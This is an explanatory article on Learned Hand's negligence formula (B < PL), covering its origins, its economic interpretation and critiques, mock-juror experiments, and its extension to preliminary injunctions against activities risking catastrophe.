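# The Hand formula for negligence and its use on unlikely catastrophes

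## What is the Hand formula and where did it come from?

The Hand formula is a test for negligence, which in law means a failure to take the care a reasonable person would. Under the test, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), which lawyers write as B < PL. It is named after Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, who wrote it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about who should pay for a sunken barge. Judges have since used its reasoning to decide whether to stop an activity before it does harm, and lawyers, economists and philosophers have applied it to dangers as large as human extinction.

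### Where the formula fits in the law of negligence

Negligence is part of tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with compensation for wrongful injury. In common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking too little care, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. For example, a driver owes a duty of care to other road users. If she looks at her phone and runs into a cyclist, she breaches that duty and causes his broken collarbone, for which he can sue. If the cyclist had swerved so suddenly that no driver could have stopped, his claim would fail on causation, however careless the driver was.

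The Hand formula concerns breach, one of the elements of negligence. Kelley (2001) points out in *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* that most American judges of the 1940s explained breach by describing how an ordinary reasonable person would behave. That description doesn't specify how much trouble a reasonable person would go to, and the formula is one way to answer that question.

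The economists Feldman and Kim (2005) stress in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the formula determines only whether someone was negligent, and that liability depends on the rule the law attaches to negligence. A court may also reduce a claimant's award if he was contributorily negligent, meaning that he took too little care of himself or his property. Under American shipping law at the time of *Carroll Towing*, negligent parties split the damages equally.

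### *The T.J. Hooper* (1932)

Fifteen years before the formula, Hand (1932) had already weighed the cost of a precaution against a danger in *The T. J. Hooper*, a case about radios. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast toward New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. By noon the next day they were in a gale. The last barge in each tow began to leak, the pumps on both failed, and both sank after their crews had got off. The owners of the coal sued the barges, the owner of the barges sued the tugs, and the tugs' owner asked the court to limit its liability.

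Hand dealt with the barges first. March gales are not unusual on that coast, so a coal barge has to be fit to meet one, with pumps to handle the leaks it causes. He had more difficulty with the tugs. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received some version of the Arlington weather report. The tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed the worse forecast that evening because their only radios were the crews' private sets, which did not work.

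*The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's case brief for economics students, reprints the passage on the radios. Hand wrote that an owner could get an adequate set at small cost, that it was reasonably reliable if maintained, and that it was "a source of great protection" to the barges in tow. He weighed only these points, without algebra or figures for the cost or the protection, though anyone who knows the later formula can recognize a small B and a large PL.

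The case is better known for Hand's response to the argument from custom, which was that tug owners in general did not supply radios. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the legal standard. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so courts must finally decide what care the law demands. Some precautions are so pressing that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." He did not strictly need to go that far, because on his reading of the evidence there was no custom to overrule. One line equipped its tugs, and the rest left the matter to their crews. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a study guide, reports trial testimony that radio use was "almost" a universal practice. Both accounts can be true if most tugs carried a radio and hardly any owner had paid for it.

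### From words to algebra

Hand began to state the test in words in the late 1930s. In 1934 the American Law Institute, which he had helped to found, had published its first *Restatement of the Law of Torts*, an attempt to put the judge-made rules in order. The *Restatement* defined a risk as unreasonable when it outweighed "what the law regards as the utility of the act." The law professor Richard Wright (2003) went through Hand's negligence opinions in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, a hostile and very thorough study, and counted eleven that refer to a test of this kind, all from 1938 to 1949.

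The earliest case, *Gunnarson v. Robert Jacob, Inc.* (1938), concerned a yacht captain who died when gas from a leaking tank exploded in the galley. Hand described "an equation" that weighs the gravity of the harm, "multiplied into the chance of its occurrence," against the "expense, inconvenience and loss" of taking precautions. Two years later, in *Conway v. O'Brien*, which concerned a car accident by a covered bridge, he listed the same factors and added that they were "practically not susceptible of any quantitative estimate."

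Kelley and Wright both think Hand took the idea from the *Restatement*. The evidence is circumstantial. The dates fit, and Hand was active in the Institute. He cited other sections of the *Restatement* in his opinions but never the one containing this idea, and Wright suspects he knew how little support it had in decided cases. Hand's biographer told Wright that the judge's papers do not mention the test outside the published opinions, so there is no account from Hand to check the theory against.

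### *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947)

The *Anna C* was a covered barge carrying flour owned by the United States. Conners Marine Company owned the barge and had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad, along with a bargee, or attendant, to look after it. On January 4, 1944, it lay at the end of Pier 52, on the Manhattan side of the Hudson, with five more barges tied up outside it. The tug *Carroll* came to pull a barge out of the neighboring row, but a line between the two rows blocked the way. A deckhand from Carroll Towing, which owned the tug, and a harbormaster from Grace Line, which had chartered it, boarded the barges, readjusted the moorings to their satisfaction, and threw off the line. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke loose.

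Wind and tide carried them down to the next pier, where a tanker's propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. The barge tipped, dumped its flour and sank. Two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke away, and the Second Circuit treated his explanation for his absence as a fabrication.

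Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, Conners, and not to the deckhand and the harbormaster, who had been careless with the moorings. Conners was claiming for damage to the barge, and the court had to decide whether it had to bear part of the loss because its bargee was away. The trial judge had ruled that it did not, relying on earlier decisions that a captain may leave a vessel once he has moored it properly.

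Hand separated the "collision damages" from the "sinking damages." Conners could recover the collision damages in full, since a bargee on board could not have prevented the breakaway; the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored his protests. But a bargee who did his duty would have gone below at once, found the hole and called to the tugs. The bargee's absence therefore contributed to the sinking damages, and if it was a fault, Conners could recover only two thirds of them, one third from each of the other two companies. Hand thus introduced the formula to judge how much care a claimant should have taken of its own property, and applying it reduced the claimant's award.

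To decide whether the absence was a fault, Hand went through the earlier cases on unattended vessels. Kelley counts thirteen, of which seven went against the absent bargee or captain and six did not. The Second Circuit had once blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast while stevedores, as he must have known they might, cast off his lines. It had also excused one who was away on his own business from nine in the morning until half past one. Hand concluded that "there is no general rule," and he used algebra to explain why there could not be one. Every vessel will break from her moorings at some time, so the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that she will break away, the gravity of the resulting injury, and the burden of adequate precautions. All three change with the place, the hour and the weather, and so does the duty. He introduced the symbols rather diffidently: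 "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief" to use them.

Hand then applied the inequality without numbers. He reasoned that the danger is greater if a storm threatens, or if the barge lies in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly moving other barges. As for the burden, he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison." In the short days of January, amid wartime traffic, one could expect hasty and careless work, so it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless he had some excuse. Hand limited the ruling to those hours and left open whether a bargee also had to be aboard at night. Feldman and Kim put the cost of raising the *Anna C* at $2,000, so at least one part of the loss had a price, but Hand did not use it.

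Students seldom see how Hand applied the formula. Kelley looked through the American torts casebooks then in print and found the formula in all of them, but only two included enough of the opinion to show its application. Wright argues that Hand did not apply it at all. He says the decision depended on the lack of an excuse for the bargee's absence, and that a genuine excuse would apparently have cleared Conners however great the danger. Wright seems right about the final step, but Hand did compare danger with burden, though very roughly, in his remarks on the crowded harbor and the short days.

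### What B, P and L stand for

The burden B is the money that the omitted precaution would have required, plus any benefits given up, such as a bargee's time ashore. The loss L is the size of the harm if it happens, measured in the same units as B. The probability P is loosely the chance of the harm, but strictly the amount by which the precaution would have lowered that chance, because the precaution's benefit is limited to the harm it would prevent.

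The expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If an accident could turn out in several ways, the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. This is an average over many similar cases, and the actual loss in any single case may be zero or far larger.

Suppose a café has a cellar hatch in the sidewalk, and that passers-by face these dangers over a year (the figures are invented):

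| Outcome | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Broken hip | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 |
| Death | 1 in 50,000 | $10,000,000 | $200 |
| Expected loss | | | $450 |

A guard rail would prevent two-thirds of falls, whatever their severity, and so lower the expected loss by $300 a year. A café owner who goes without the rail is negligent if it costs $200 a year, but not if it costs $400. Although $400 is less than the full expected loss of $450, the rail would leave a third of that loss in place. An attendant who stood by the hatch all day might remove the danger entirely, but the owner would not be negligent for declining to hire one at $15,000 a year. In this example, a death is fifty times less likely than a broken hip but causes fifty times the loss, so the two add equally to the total.

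What a precaution achieves also depends on what other people do. In an example from Feldman and Kim, there is a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss, and the victim could halve that chance for $40. This would reduce the expected loss by $50, so a victim who does nothing is negligent. But if the injurer has already spent $60 and removed the danger, the victim's $40 would achieve nothing. A bargee was worth having on the *Anna C* only because tug crews were sometimes careless, and Feldman and Kim conclude that Hand judged Conners in light of how crews actually behaved, without assuming that everyone else would take ideal care.

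The strict reading of P also reveals a mismatch in *Carroll Towing*. Hand's first variable was the probability that the barge would break away, but he had just found that a bargee could not have prevented the breakaway. A bargee could only have reduced the chance that the barge would sink once it had a hole in it. Wright criticizes the opinion for this mismatch, and Kelley raises a problem about causation. In the court's view, a bargee with a good excuse could be ashore without fault, and the *Anna C* would still have sunk if this bargee's absence had been excused. Whether his fault caused the sinking therefore depends on whether he is compared with a blameless bargee who was on board or one who was ashore with an excuse.

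Hand last returned to the formula in 1949, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a case about a truck that skidded on ice. He wrote that only one of the three quantities, the care taken, could ever be estimated, and often not even that. Statistics on the probability were never available. He called all such attempts "illusory" and said that, if they were useful at all, it was for directing attention to whichever factor might decide the case. In later decades, economic readings of the formula used it to identify precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent, which depends on quantities Hand had given up trying to measure.

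## What does the formula require, and do courts and jurors follow it?

The formula owes its later fame largely to Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who became a federal appeals judge. From 1972, Posner argued that the formula expressed the economic purpose of negligence law, which is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. He and the economist William Landes extended the argument to torts in general. In *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987), they argue that tort rules on the whole encourage both injurers and victims to invest the right amount in safety.

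### How much care is enough

Precautions usually come in degrees. On the economic reading, a person should keep adding care until the next step costs as much as the expected loss it prevents. B and PL are then the cost and benefit of one more step, not of all the steps together.

Suppose that sparks from a workshop are certain to do $1,000 of damage to a neighbor's hay within a year if the owner does nothing, and that she can buy protection in steps of $100. If she spends B dollars on care, the probability of harm is 1/√(1 + B/100), a formula from the law professor Gabriel Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (2023). Each step therefore reduces the probability by less than the one before.

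| Spent on care | Probability of fire | Expected loss | Loss prevented by the last $100 | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| $100 | 71% | $707 | $293 | $807 |
| $200 | 58% | $577 | $130 | $777 |
| $300 | 50% | $500 | $77 | $800 |

The owner should spend $200. The second $100 prevents $130 of expected loss, but the third prevents only $77, so the combined cost in the last column is lowest at $200.

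A court that compared total cost with total benefit would get this wrong. Spending $300 prevents $500 of expected loss in total, so an owner who stopped at $200 would look negligent, even though the third $100 would have prevented only $77 of loss. The same mistake can also excuse an owner who spent too little. If the neighbor complains that she should have spent $700, which on this curve would prevent $646 of loss, a court comparing totals would clear her even if she spent nothing, although the first $100 would have prevented $293.

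In practice the claimant has to name a particular precaution that the defendant left out, which keeps the comparison closer to a single added step of care. *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988), described in Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), is a rare case with real figures. Zapata had lost money to forged checks. Its bank examined the signatures on a small random share of checks, and Zapata argued that the bank should have examined them all. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, noted that doing so would have cost about $125,000 more a year and stopped few, if any, additional forgeries. The bank won, and what it spent on its system as a whole did not matter.

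Liability is supposed to make people choose the right level of care. If the workshop owner spends only $100, she is negligent and must pay for the fires, so her expected cost is $807. If she spends $200, she owes nothing further. Strict liability, under which she pays for the harm whatever care she took, leads her to the same choice, because spending $200 gives her the lowest total expected cost, $777. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $577 of expected loss, which is the neighbor under negligence and the owner under strict liability.

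### Criticism from within economics

Weil's objection to the formula begins with that remaining loss. Many critics object to economic efficiency as a goal, or to adding up risks across different people. Weil, who has since written about liability for harm from AI, grants the goal of efficiency and assumes that judges and juries are unbiased, but still thinks the formula is the wrong test for much of the harm that strangers do to each other.

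Weil's first complaint about negligence is that it lets people pass reasonable risks on to others. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing, so she has no financial reason to count that danger when she decides whether a trip is worth making. Courts could in principle treat staying at home as the precaution she failed to take, but they don't. Weil thinks they would struggle to, because they cannot tell what a trip was worth to the driver or what a dog is worth to its owner. As a result, people make too many marginal trips and keep too many dangerous dogs. He compares strict liability to a carbon tax, which charges for the expected damage from each ton of emissions even if the emitter's equipment is sensible.

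Landes and Posner knew of this problem. One of their model cases is *Nussbaum v. Lacapo*, in which a golfer's ball flew off the course and hit someone. They thought the formula explained the decision well, because such injuries are very rare and even professionals sometimes slice. Weil is willing to assume that they had the balance right, but he replies that golfers and course operators should still take the injuries into account when they decide how much to play and how large a course to build.

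The formula can also lead to too little activity. In an example Weil takes from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, a factory can run at low or high output and can prevent all harm to its neighbors by spending $120 to raise its smokestack.

| | Low output | High output |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before precautions | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Harm to neighbors with the short stack | $110 | $130 |
| Cost of raising the stack | $120 | $120 |
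| Does the formula require it? | No | Yes |
| What the factory keeps under negligence | $1,000 | $980 |
| Profit minus harm and precautions | $890 | $980 |

At low output, raising the stack costs more than the harm, so the factory doesn't have to do it and owes the neighbors nothing, but at high output it must raise the stack. The factory therefore stays small and keeps $1,000, although it and its neighbors together would be $90 better off if it expanded and raised the stack. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the neighbors $110 at low output, leaving it with $890, so it would choose to expand.

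Weil's second complaint, which he presents as new, is about the activities people choose. Someone who drives an SUV instead of a small car, or keeps a rottweiler instead of a poodle, puts others in more danger even when careful. Courts do not treat driving an SUV as unreasonable, and Weil thinks they are right, since for many owners the benefit exceeds the added danger. Posner accepted a similar limit on the formula for whole industries. Applied literally, it would require courts to ask whether canals should replace railroads, and he did not expect them to try.

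The formula could still discourage the riskier choice indirectly, by requiring more care from those who make it. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly care reduces risk. Suppose each $100 spent on care removes 1% of the remaining probability of harm. Another $100 is then worth spending as long as 1% of the remaining expected loss is more than $100, so a careful person stops once the expected loss has fallen to $10,000, whether the possible injury is $20,000 or $50,000. If harm is certain without any care, reaching that point costs about $6,900 for the smaller injury and about $16,000 for the larger. The person who chose the more dangerous option pays the whole difference, and strangers face the same expected loss either way.

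Other people are worse off on the curve behind the workshop table, where an injury just large enough to justify $100 of care leaves them with $241 of expected loss, and one just large enough to justify $1,000 leaves them with $2,049. Each further $100 of required care comes with more than $200 of further uncompensated risk, so whoever picks the riskier option bears less than a third of the added cost. Weil does not insist that real risks follow this curve, but he argues that the formula handles the choice well only for one special shape of curve, and that real risks follow curves of many shapes.

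The remaining complaint is that courts make mistakes. A $900 precaution that lowers the chance of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so it is worth taking. But an injurer who omits it pays for the injury only if a court finds him negligent, so he expects to save money by omitting it unless he thinks that finding is more than 90% likely. Posner himself called any standard of care "a crude approximation to optimality." Weil doubts that courts working from crude estimates could get nine out of ten such close cases right.

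Smaller errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the workshop owner who spends $200 faces a 20% risk that a court will wrongly find her careless, and that spending $300 would remove it. The third $100 then saves her 20% of $577, or about $115, in expected damages, but prevents only $77 of harm. She will overspend because a little more care frees her from liability for the entire loss. Strict liability avoids both problems because what she owes does not depend on how a court judges her care.

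The main reply, from Landes and Posner, is that strict liability distorts victims' conduct. Posner's favorite example is a railroad whose sparks set fire to crops beside the track. If the railroad must pay for every burned field, the farmer has no reason to plant farther from the track or to use the land beside it for something that doesn't burn. A defense of contributory negligence deals with a careless farmer, but not with a careful one who plants next to the track.

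Weil accepts most of this. Injurers and victims would each choose best if each bore the whole loss, but no rule can make both bear it. He would keep the formula where the two sides deal voluntarily, as a hotel and its guests do, because prices can reflect the danger. Between careful strangers, he would divide the loss according to how much each side's choices contributed to it. A rule that leaves the whole loss on a pedestrian who did nothing wrong is also a decision about who should pay, and often the driver could have reduced the danger more easily. The reply based on victims' conduct seems strongest where people can easily keep out of the way, as the farmer can, and it weakens as the danger spreads to people who have nowhere else to go.

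### Do courts use the formula?

Landes and Posner made a claim about history as well as efficiency. In a passage Wright quotes, they say Hand only made explicit what "had long been the implicit meaning of negligence." On this view, it hardly matters that judges seldom mention the formula, because they were already reasoning that way.

Wright tested the claim first on Hand himself. He searched for opinions that mentioned negligence and were written by Hand or his cousin Augustus, who sat on the same court, and found 331 from 1914 to 1961. Augustus never mentioned the test. Learned Hand mentioned it between 1938 and 1949, but in only eleven of the sixty-one he wrote in those years, and Wright concludes that it decided none of the eleven. Hand's colleagues didn't adopt the test either. Within two years of *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit heard two cases very similar to it. In one, ice punctured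 a scow while its bargee was away. In the other, a float carrying railroad cars broke loose with nobody aboard. The court excused the owner both times without mentioning the formula, and Hand joined the opinion about the scow.

The finding that the test decided none of the eleven cases depends on what counts as using it. In *Sidney Blumenthal & Co. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1943), a tug set out despite storm warnings and the cargo was lost. Hand wrote that waiting would have delayed the tug by only a few hours, whereas the risk was "most substantial." In *Barbarino v. Stanhope Steamship Co.* (1945), a stevedore company had not told its men to stand clear while it raised a boom. Booms rarely fell, but Hand noted that a warning would have taken a few seconds. Wright sees no real balancing in either case, and he notes that in *Blumenthal* Hand also relied on what other watermen did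 that afternoon. But weighing a few hours' delay against a serious danger to cargo is a comparison of B with PL, though a very easy one. Wright's evidence better supports the claim that the formula never settled a close case than the claim that Hand never weighed anything.

Later evidence also supports Wright. From 1947 to July 2002, state courts cited *Carroll Towing* forty-nine times and federal appeals courts cited it fifty-seven times. Some of those citations were not for the formula. Twenty-five of the fifty-seven came from the Seventh Circuit after Posner joined it, almost all in opinions by Posner or his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook. Standard jury instructions almost never include the test.

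Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Jaeger quotes Gregory Keating, who approaches negligence through social contract theory and wrote in 1996 that the formula "does not seem to dominate American negligence practice." Jaeger also cites Gary Schwartz's study of nineteenth-century tort opinions from New Hampshire and California. Schwartz found no case in which the expense of a precaution was enough to excuse leaving it out, which counts against the idea that judges had always weighed costs without saying so.

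In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid openly rejected the comparison. A cricket ball had traveled a hundred yards, cleared the fence and injured Miss Stone on the road outside. Lord Reid thought it right to consider how likely such an injury was and how serious it might be, but not "the difficulty of remedial measures." He said that a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. He still decided for the club, because the risk was extremely small. In a later case, *Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, he gave the burden a limited role, saying that someone may have to remove even a small risk if it is real and easy to remove.

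The American Law Institute has moved closer to the Hand formula. Section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm, defines negligence as a failure to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances." It lists the "primary factors" to consider: the foreseeable likelihood of harm (P), its foreseeable severity (L), and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk (B). Jaeger reads the section as largely adopting the formula, though scholars dispute this. The section does not require multiplying P by L and comparing the product with B, and the word "primary" leaves room for other considerations.

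Readers of early drafts told Weil that courts don't really apply the formula. He answered that it states an ideal which vaguer tests approximate. A reasonable person would not spend more to avoid a danger to herself than the danger would cost her, and would not be much more cautious on behalf of others. This seems a fair account of why people find the formula plausible, but it does not show that the people who decide negligence cases, usually jurors in the United States, think that way.

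### Five experiments with mock jurors

Judges generally leave the question of breach to the jury and say little about what reasonable care means. The formula might therefore describe the law even if no judge mentioned it, provided that jurors instinctively weighed costs and risks. Jaeger tested this possibility against a rival view that legal theorists have drawn from Kant. In its strict version, a person acts unreasonably by imposing a significant risk on others without their consent, whatever it would have cost to avoid the risk.

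Across five experiments, 1,046 American adults recruited online each read one short case that gave the cost of the missing precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). They then rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant was negligent. Jaeger chose the numbers so that the low value of B was always less than PL and the high value always more, so someone who followed the formula exactly would respond only to B. If ratings also changed with P or L, participants were giving the risk a weight that the formula does not.

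In the first case, a farmer named Dylan chose a cheaper way of farming that could cause a landslide, and a landslide destroyed the barn of Pat, a farmer downhill. The safer method would have cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. The second experiment was adapted from *Bolton v. Stone*. Danny built a cricket field without safety netting, which would have cost $4 or $14,400, and a ball injured someone in the park next door. The chance of such an injury over three years was 1% or 40%, and the expected injury was valued at $600 or $24,000. In the third experiment, a company ran the cricket field.

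The fourth experiment returned to the farmers and varied both B and P by a factor of one hundred so that Jaeger could compare their effects fairly. The fifth repeated the fourth but told participants which method a cost-benefit analysis favored.

The table shows the change in the average rating on the eight-point scale. The figure in parentheses is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, leaving out variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

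| Experiment | Participants | Low B instead of high B | High P instead of low P | High L instead of low L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmers | 214 | +1.60 (0.145) | +0.96 (0.058) | No significant effect |
| 2. Cricket, individual | 199 | +0.83 (0.064) | +0.48 (0.022) | +0.75 (0.053) |
| 3. Cricket, company | 209 | No significant effect | +0.69 (0.048) | No significant effect |
| 4. Farmers, new figures | 215 | +0.79 (0.034) | +1.41 (0.099) | Not tested separately |
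| 5. Farmers, answer given | 209 | +1.31 (0.102) | +0.94 (0.056) | Not tested separately |

B mattered in four of the five experiments, so the formula captures part of how people judge. P mattered in all five, including the one in which participants were shown the cost-benefit answer, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the result. Neither factor clearly outweighed the other. P had the larger effect in the fourth experiment and B in the fifth, but either difference could have been due to chance.

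Some individual results differ greatly from what the formula requires. In the first experiment, 44% of the relevant participants found Dylan negligent for not spending $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. In the second, 69% found Danny negligent for not spending $14,400 to prevent an expected loss of $6. The Kantian view does not explain that verdict either, because the risk was small by any measure. B, P and L together never accounted for more than about 21% of the variation in ratings.

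Custom may explain some of the rest. In an earlier study by Jaeger, with 210 participants, judgments changed with the share of people who would have taken the precaution, but not with whether it was worth its cost. Hand refused to treat custom as decisive in *The T.J. Hooper*, but jurors may give it a good deal of weight.

Even the effect of B is uncertain evidence that people follow the formula. The low values of B were tiny, and participants may have thought that anyone who can prevent an injury for $4 should do it, without comparing the $4 to anything. Jaeger treats the measured effect as an upper limit on the influence of cost-benefit reasoning. The third experiment found no effect, which might mean that people are less willing to excuse a company for skipping an expensive precaution, though a single result could also be chance. All the participants read short texts and answered alone,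 whereas real jurors sit through a trial and then deliberate.

The weak influence of L is most relevant to unlikely catastrophes. In the formula, a hundredfold increase in the loss counts as much as a hundredfold increase in its probability. In the first experiment, making the barn a hundred times more valuable changed the average rating by 0.02 points. Jaeger notes that this fits research on how people choose between losses. Most would rather face a 45% chance of losing $6,000 than a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. If jurors judge other people's risks the same way, they will be more lenient toward someone who creates a very small chance of a very large harm than they would be if they applied the formula.

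Jaeger left deaths out of the cases because people are reluctant to put a price on a life, and suggests that the size of the loss might count for more if deaths were included. The way lawyers present a risk may also matter. A design flaw that gives each of 100,000 users an extra 0.1% chance of injury in a year can also be described as 100 more injuries a year, and Jaeger expects the second description to help the injured side. Lawyers could not do this with a danger that would strike everyone at once or not at all, because its small probability does not produce a steady number of victims each year.

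## How does the formula work when a court is asked to stop an activity before any harm?

Hand, Posner and the mock jurors in Jaeger's study all judged precautions after an accident. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to hold a trial, so a person who fears one has to ask a court beforehand for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A court may grant a permanent injunction after a full trial if the plaintiff has won and money would not be an adequate remedy. A preliminary injunction stops the activity until the case has been tried. In *The Black Hole Case*, a study of the lawsuits against a particle collider near Geneva, the law professor Johnson notes that an American court can hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction as soon as ten days after the defendant receives notice, and that the order may then last for years.

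Waiting for the trial would make the decision more accurate, but by then some of the damage may be impossible to undo. Courts therefore reserve preliminary injunctions for irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid after the trial could not make good. Lichtman's *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) identifies several kinds. No sum could compensate for some harms, such as the loss of a child. For others, money would be enough, but the defendant could not pay it. Most often, money would be enough, but the court has no reliable way to work out the amount. Human extinction would be irreparable on any of these grounds.

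### Posner's formula for preliminary injunctions

The best-known formula for these decisions comes from a dispute over surgical staplers. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer in financial trouble, had made American Hospital Supply its exclusive distributor in the United States. In June 1985 the distributor confirmed that their contract was renewed. The next day Hospital Products announced that it considered the contract over, and soon telegraphed the distributor's dealers to say so. The distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction. Hospital Products, which had meanwhile filed for bankruptcy, appealed to the Seventh Circuit.

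Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, started from the mistakes a judge can make when he rules before the evidence is complete. If he refuses the order and the plaintiff later wins, his mistake costs whatever irreparable harm the plaintiff suffered in the meantime (Hp). If he grants it and the plaintiff later loses, his mistake costs the irreparable harm that the order did to the defendant (Hd). Let P be the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. Refusing then has an expected cost of P × Hp, and granting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × Hd. The judge should make the cheaper mistake, so he should grant the order only if:

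P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning must thus show that her harm would be more than one and a half times the defendant's. If either decision would harm third parties, the judge adds their harm to that of the party the decision would hurt.

Posner called this "a procedural counterpart" to Hand's negligence formula and said it only summarized what courts already did. Like Hand, he applied it without numbers. The distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, but nobody had estimated how much of that it stood to lose. The loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and could not have paid damages. Hospital Products, however, could collect from the distributor's $5 million bond if the injunction turned out to be wrong. The Seventh Circuit upheld the injunction.

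Before Posner, the law professor John Leubsdorf described the same comparison in words in 1978. In his example, a man on welfare claims another $20 a month, which would be worth $32 a month to him because he could buy food in bulk. He asks the judge to order the welfare agency to pay it until the trial, which is five months away, so he has $160 at stake and the agency has $100. Neither could recover its loss afterwards, because he has no money and the agency is immune from claims for past months. If his chance of winning is 40%, refusing the order has an expected cost of $64 (40% of $160) and granting it has an expected cost of $60 (60% of $100), so the judge should grant it even though the man will probably lose at trial.

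Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, attacked the example and the method. She argued that $20 buys $20 of groceries and that the man could not resell them for $32. With $100 at stake on each side, the less likely winner should be refused. Her resale argument seems mistaken, because the man means to eat the food and would otherwise pay more for it. But she was right that the answer depends on small assumptions. At a 40% chance of winning, the order is justified only if his stake is above $150, and Leubsdorf put it at $160.

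Mullenix also thought Posner's comparison with Hand was misleading. She argued that a court can in principle put figures on the quantities in a negligence case, but a judge in a hurried hearing cannot sensibly put a figure on the plaintiff's chance of winning. Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, called the formula part of "a wholesale revision" of the law. Injunctions come from equity, a branch of law that gave judges discretion where fixed rules would be too rigid, and Swygert thought algebra was out of place there.

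Lichtman accepts the formula's purpose but thinks it leaves out half of the errors. Suppose a court lets a company continue research that the court later finds infringed a patent. The patent holder has lost something, and the company has also gained results it had no right to. Lichtman would count such irreversible gains alongside the losses. Lichtman would also have judges concentrate on who is likely to win, because they are best equipped to answer that question.

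### The chance of winning and the chance of an accident

The P in Posner's formula is the chance that the plaintiff wins the lawsuit, whereas Hand's P is the chance of the accident. In a contract dispute, the harm is usually under way by the time of the hearing, and the main doubt is who is in the right. In a suit over a possible catastrophe, it is also uncertain whether the catastrophe would happen if nobody stopped the activity.

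Such a suit therefore needs both probabilities. Let W be the plaintiff's chance of winning, and keep P, L and B for Hand's quantities, with B as the cost of halting the activity until the trial is over. The plaintiff's harm is now an expected loss, PL, so the judge should grant the order if:

W × PL > (1 − W) × B

If the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, W and 1 − W cancel and leave Hand's formula, B < PL. A plaintiff with a weaker case must show a larger expected loss. If the chance of winning is 10%, the expected loss (PL) must be more than nine times the cost of delay (B).

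Suppose plaintiffs with a 10% chance of winning want to stop an experiment that might destroy humanity. Assume the loss would be $30 quadrillion, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and that delay would cost $1 billion.

| Chance of the accident | Expected loss (PL) | Expected cost of refusing (10% of PL) | Expected cost of granting (90% of $1 billion) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $30 million | $3 million | $900 million | Refused |
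| 1 in 10 million | $3 billion | $300 million | $900 million | Refused |
| 1 in a million | $30 billion | $3 billion | $900 million | Granted |

The formula favors stopping the activity if the probability of an accident is above three in ten million, but the result depends just as much on the plaintiffs' chance of winning. If the accident probability is one in a million, they need only a little over a 3% chance of winning, but if it is one in a billion, they need about 97%. An enormous potential loss is therefore not enough to justify stopping the activity, because a small enough probability can offset it.

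For a preliminary injunction, the accident probability should strictly cover only the time until the trial ends, since a permanent injunction could deal with any later danger. An experiment that would not reach dangerous energies for five years might therefore justify a trial but not a preliminary injunction.

Whether the plaintiffs' chance of winning depends on the chance of an accident varies with the legal claim. If they claim that running the experiment is negligent, evidence that an accident is more likely also improves their chance of winning. If they claim only that the government failed to file a required report, their chance of winning may be the same whether the machine is harmless or deadly.

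The bond is another difficulty because private citizens who want to halt a billion-dollar project probably could not promise to cover the defendant's losses, as a large distributor could in the stapler case. If the citizens lost at trial, the cost of delay would also be irreparable, so the table counts all of it against them.

### Can a court forbid negligence in advance?

A plaintiff with no legal claim has zero chance of winning, however large the expected loss. If the activity breaks a safety regulation, the claim is easy to state. Johnson asks whether, without such a regulation, a court may stop an activity simply because it is unreasonably dangerous, which he calls enjoining negligence.

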